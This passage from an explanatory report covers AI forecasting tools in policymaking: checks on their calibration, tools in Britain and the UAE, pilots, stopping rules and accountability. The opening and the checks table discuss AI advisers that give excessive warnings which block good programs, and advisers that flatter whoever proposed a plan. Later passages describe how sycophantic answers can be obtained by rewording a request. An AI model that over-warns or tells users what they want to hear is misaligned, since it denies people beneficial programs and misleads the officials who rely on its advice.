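Excessive warnings can also do harm. A model can use the stock argument that Hirschman described against any reform, and the simulated cities suggest that it may also overstate the chance that a reform will backfire.

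In the earlier job-training example, with $1 million lost by delaying a good program and $4 million of harm avoided by delaying a bad one, the threshold for delay was 20%. Suppose the adviser says 25% when the true chance is 2%. The official delays the program, at an average cost of:

0.98 × $1 million − 0.02 × $4 million = $0.9 million

Nobody seems to have counted the good programs that AI warnings have stopped, and doing so would be difficult because evaluators can't measure the results of a program that never ran. Cautious officials have a reason to accept even weak warnings, because they may have to answer for harm they were warned about but will rarely hear from the people a good program would have helped if they hadn't cancelled it.

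### Signs and checks

| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated probabilities | The adviser is about as confident on hard questions as on easy ones | Compare its past probabilities with outcomes for the same kind of policy |
| Poor forecasts of rare harms | Its calibration record includes hardly any harmful programs | Score the harmful cases separately |
| False precision about a new policy | It names no close precedent, yet its range is as narrow as for a familiar policy | Ask which past cases the range rests on, and widen it if they differ in an important way |
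| Agreement with the proposer | Its assessment improves when the prompt says who wrote the plan | Submit the plan as a stranger's work |
| Stories about absent effects | It explains a rise and a fall in the same outcome equally well | Include outcomes that evaluators found unchanged, and count how many it claims would change |
| Undue confidence in the user | The user feels surer but can't name a new fact | Have users record a forecast and their confidence before they see the advice, then score both versions |
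| Errors shared across agencies | Separate agencies' reports raise the same risks in similar words | Have one team use a different model and another work without AI |
| Bias from picking the best forecast | Chosen programs regularly do worse than predicted | Get a new forecast for the winner from a source that played no part in the choice |
| A long list taken as proof of safety | The report counts risks without giving the evidence that ruled each one out | Ask someone who hasn't seen the list to write another, and look for harms that only one of them includes |
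| Too many warnings | The adviser warns as strongly about past programs that did no harm | Compare how often it warns with the base rate of harm |

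## Using the forecasts in a real decision

Governments already use AI in policy work, but mostly to find and summarise evidence. The official tools meant to predict a policy's effects are new or unfinished, and nobody seems to have published how accurate any of them is. An official who uses these tools should therefore arrange the decision so that a wrong forecast does limited damage.

### What governments use now

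Policy Atlas, an AI tool built by the British innovation foundation Nesta, finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world, but does not forecast what a policy would do in Britain. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people in the health department and 10 in the Cabinet Office have tried the tool on live policy questions. One health department researcher said that it saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before.

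Other British tools also work with existing material. *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025) describes how the trade department used AI for its quick reviews of research, which had been slow and costly to write. Consult, a tool for handling responses to public consultations, has supported 38 consultations across 10 departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*.

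The data science team at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, has built a tool for testing policy changes before anyone decides on them. In *Rewiring the State*, Mulgrew (2026) gives the example of changes to Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, and their effects on household finances. Calculating how a new benefit rate changes incomes is largely arithmetic. Predicting how claimants will respond is harder, and Mulgrew gives no example of the tool doing this.

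The most ambitious official plan is in the United Arab Emirates, whose Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system in April 2025. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will track the daily impact of laws on people and the economy, and make lawmaking up to 70% faster. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) adds that the system will simulate the impact of regulations before the government issues them. The system was still under development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a newspaper report of a speech by the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, gives 2027 as the target for opening it to government bodies and legislators.

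Companies also sell forecasting tools to local governments. The Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Can AI-based tools help evaluate policy impacts?* describes ORB, which searches the web for comparable projects in other cities and estimates a range for a policy's impact, with a quality score. This resembles the recommended method of starting from the average of similar cases, but the estimates will be too favourable if cities mostly publicise their successes.

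Mulgrew reports that the Downing Street tool has made modelling faster and extended it to far more decisions. The UAE has set a target for speed. Neither speed nor the number of decisions modelled shows whether the predictions are right, which can only be checked by comparing them with what happened.

### From forecast to decision

A warning is useful only if someone has to respond to it. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Transforming Rehabilitation, a British probation reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The reform put 21 private companies in charge of supervising low- and medium-risk offenders and paid them partly by results. But reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

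Probation staff had objected to the reform, but the ministry went ahead anyway. This doesn't fit Gilbert's explanation that such failures happen because nobody asks the questions that would have revealed the flaws. The parliamentary committee that Gilbert also cites gave its warning in 2016, when the reform was already under way. An AI adviser might have repeated the staff's objections with no more effect.

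The official should therefore save the forecast before deciding, and note beside each serious warning what they will do about it and why. The record should include warnings they reject. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits from the probation reform, and because that figure was on record, Gilbert could compare it with the results.

If a likely harm is cheap to prevent, the official should change the design. For example, a school district's phone ban might lead to extra suspensions that would cost students and schools the equivalent of $200,000. Calling parents instead of suspending students would prevent this and cost $10,000 in staff time, so the change is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 5%. If the adviser puts the chance at 60%, the change is worthwhile even if the true figure is 20%. Warnings from an adviser whose probabilities nobody has checked can therefore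 still be useful for deciding on cheap fixes. The district should still ask for a new forecast of the revised plan, since the calls would add to the school office's work.

A pilot makes more sense when prevention is expensive and the forecasts are uncertain. Suppose three models predict that the ban will change suspensions by −2%, +5% and +30%. The last would be a serious problem, and trying the ban in a few schools could show which forecast is closest. A wide range justifies a pilot only if the decision would differ between its two ends. For example, if a tutoring scheme is worthwhile at any gain above 0.03 SD and the forecasts range from 0.05 to 0.40 SD, a pilot is unlikely to change the decision unless the range is wrong.

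The UAE can run real-world trials as well as the simulations it plans. Al Bayan describes a "regulations lab" that tests new technologies where existing rules block them or no rules exist. Self-driving vehicles have begun commercial service after tests through the lab, and the Cabinet is now preparing a decision to regulate them.

Small pilots can easily miss harm. If a pilot divides *N* people evenly between two groups by lottery, the standard error of the measured effect is roughly:

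standard error in SD = 2 ÷ √*N*

In a pilot with 300 people, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.12 SD. If a tutoring scheme lowered reading scores by 0.10 SD, a pilot of that size would have only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting statistically significant harm. To raise that chance to four in five, the pilot would need about 3,100 people, and more if it assigned whole schools rather than individual pupils. A small pilot is better at revealing practical problems, such as staff who misunderstand the rules.

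### What to measure and when to stop

The harms the adviser predicted belong on the evaluation's list of outcomes, but a long list can produce false alarms. If a program has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, at least one will still show statistically significant harm about 40% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by naming the few most serious harms in the published plan and treating the rest as leads to check later.

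The choice of measure can also decide whether a program appears to have done harm. After the probation reform, the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 offenders had previously committed four new offences each, or 1,200 in all. If 290 now commit 4.88 each, the total rises by 18% to 1,415, although the share alone would suggest an improvement. The reported changes are changes over time, so the reform may not have caused all of them.

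Before the program starts, the official should also write down what result would stop it, when to check for it, and who will decide. Otherwise supporters can dismiss a bad result or say they expected it.

The timing of the rule matters because some harms fade. In the Florida district that banned phones, most of the rise in suspensions later disappeared. A rule canceling the ban after any early increase would have ended it too soon. A district could instead respond in two stages. If suspensions are more than 10% above those in comparison schools after the first term, principals would stop suspending students for phone use. If suspensions are still that high in the second year, the district would end the ban.

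The more often staff check the results, the more likely they are to stop a harmless program by mistake. If they test each of nine months' figures separately, a harmless ban has about a 20% chance of showing statistically significant harm in at least one month. But if they wait for statistical significance before acting, they will seldom stop a harmful program in a small pilot. Staff can reasonably make a cheap change on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before cancelling the program.

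Someone then has to score the forecast. This is easy to neglect once the decision is old, so the official can set a date at the start and name the person who will do it. The Downing Street team already has a similar tool for government departments. Mulgrew says it flags whether a department's reports tend to be too optimistic and whether its measures for reducing risks usually work. An agency could keep the same kind of record for its AI adviser.

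### Harms that a pilot cannot reveal

Some harms appear only when a program reaches everyone. In the earlier example of a town with too few vacancies, a trial of job training showed a large gain although no more people were in work. Comparing the whole town with a similar town that had no training would show zero effect, because half of the job seekers would find work in each.

A staggered roll-out makes this comparison possible by introducing a program in some areas before others, ideally in random order. Kapoor and Magesan could estimate the effect of Toronto's countdown displays because the city had installed them gradually. The areas have to be large enough to contain the effect. If people commute between the towns, a trained worker may take a job from someone in the comparison town. The gaps between stages also have to be long enough for harm to appear, or the program will reach everyone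 before the first results arrive.

Staggering a change may be impossible when a product has a single national market. If the new OxyContin tablets had replaced the old ones in only some states, dealers could have brought the old ones in from the others. Officials can still collect data beforehand on outcomes that might get worse, such as heroin deaths, and identify the places where the change should have the largest effect. Researchers could then compare those places with others soon after the change.

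Other harms take years to appear. Setting a law to expire unless legislators renew it gives them a reason to look at the results, but the expiry date has to be late enough for there to be results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive in the probation case, so a two-year law would have come up for renewal with hardly any evidence. The government also needs to be able to end its contracts when the law expires. If it still owes companies for another five years, legislators have a reason to renew the law regardless of the results.

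Even an expiry date ten years away would have been too early for the Cambridge-Somerville program, where signs of harm appeared after thirty years. Long follow-up is much easier if evaluators plan for it from the start. They need to keep a secure list of who took part and who was in the comparison group, and get permission to link it to later court, health and employment records. If the comparison group joins the program after a year, later differences will be hard to interpret. Where delayed harm is plausible and it is fair to make people wait, some areas could go without the program for longer.

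The daily tracking that the UAE plans could catch a sudden harm quickly. But without a comparison group, it couldn't show whether a new regulation had caused a rise in business closures.

If a harm would be permanent but would not show up in a pilot, officials have to decide largely on the forecast and how serious a mistake would be. They may be able to choose a version that is easier to reverse, such as renting equipment and keeping the old service open instead of closing it and selling its buildings.

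### Who answers for a decision that followed wrong advice

In Britain, ministers are accountable for their officials' decisions. *REWIRING THE STATE AND THE FUTURE CIVIL SERVICE* (Romeo, 2026) explains that there has been no distinction between the decisions of officials and those of ministers since a Court of Appeal case in 1943. By that reasoning, an official who relies on a model's forecast is still making the minister's decision. Al Hammadi takes a similar position for the UAE in the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), insisting that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* (van de Laar) supports this position on the grounds that policymakers can answer for what they do, unlike AI systems.

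Which mistakes deserve blame is less clear. If an official approves 20 programs, each with a 5% chance of doing harm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The official may still have judged all 20 correctly. It is fairer to judge officials on whether they looked for side effects, checked the adviser's record on similar policies and followed the stopping rule. An official who relied on a tool with no published accuracy record has a weaker defence.

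An official who wants a plan approved can also misuse a forecast by rewording the request until the model gives a reassuring answer, then citing that answer as independent advice. Mulgrew says the Downing Street team tests its models for sycophancy before releasing them, trains users in the risks and has encountered little sycophancy. That is only mildly reassuring, because most people who used a highly sycophantic assistant in an earlier experiment did not notice its sycophancy. Saving every request, not just the final answer, would make repeated rewording visible.

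Responsibility can also disappear over time. Gilbert describes policymakers who, to avoid a measurable failure, choose goals so distant that everyone responsible has moved on before anyone can tell whether the policy worked. The record should therefore name the person who approved the program and whoever currently has the power to stop it.

People harmed by a policy need some way to challenge it. Al Hammadi says that when an AI agent issues business licences, for example, applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and contest a wrong decision. A tenant who loses a home because of a new benefit rule, however, may have no individual decision to contest. Publishing the forecast would at least let tenants see whether the government knew of the risk. But it would also give officials a reason not to ask for a forecast, unless the rules required one for every large program.

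### Can a forecast replace a trial?

One view is that governments should use forecasts only to help choose which programs to test. Another is that a good forecast can sometimes replace the test.

Vivalt's results allow a rough comparison between the two. On the questions where Vivalt could remove the chance variation in the trials, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.0145. By the formula above, chance gives a trial of *N* people a squared error of about 4 ÷ *N*. The forecasts were therefore about as accurate, on average, as a trial of:

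4 ÷ 0.0145 ≈ 276 people

A forecast takes minutes, and if the only alternative is a pilot with 100 people, it may be the better guide to the size of the effect. But a trial with 3,100 people would have a squared error about one-eleventh of the forecast's. The forecasts may also fail on the few harmful programs even if their average error is low.

The argument for replacing trials with AI forecasts is strongest when the stakes are low or when no trial is possible. Suppose a program would do £50 million of harm if it went wrong, and the adviser puts the chance of that at 2%. Even a perfect trial would prevent only £1 million of harm on average, so a trial that costs £2 million isn't worth running to prevent this harm. But if the true chance is 6%, the trial would prevent £3 million of harm on average and is worth running. The decision to skip the trial therefore depends on a small probability,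 and small probabilities are the hardest to check.

If governments use forecasts to choose which programs to test, a wrong forecast does less harm, because the trial can correct it. They can then favour the programs whose effects are most uncertain by ranking programs by the high end of the forecast range. This is risky when deciding what to fund, because it favours the programs we know least about. It is more sensible when deciding what to test, because a trial could change the decision about an uncertain program that might have a large benefit.

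Governments that replaced most trials with forecasts would also lose a way to check the forecasts. Much of the information models have about programs comes from published evaluations, and without new ones they would have little evidence to draw on when conditions changed. A government that skips trials for programs forecast to be safe could still test a random sample of them. If 5% of those programs were in fact harmful, a sample of 50 would include at least one harmful program 92% of the time, though each trial would have to be large enough to detect the harm.
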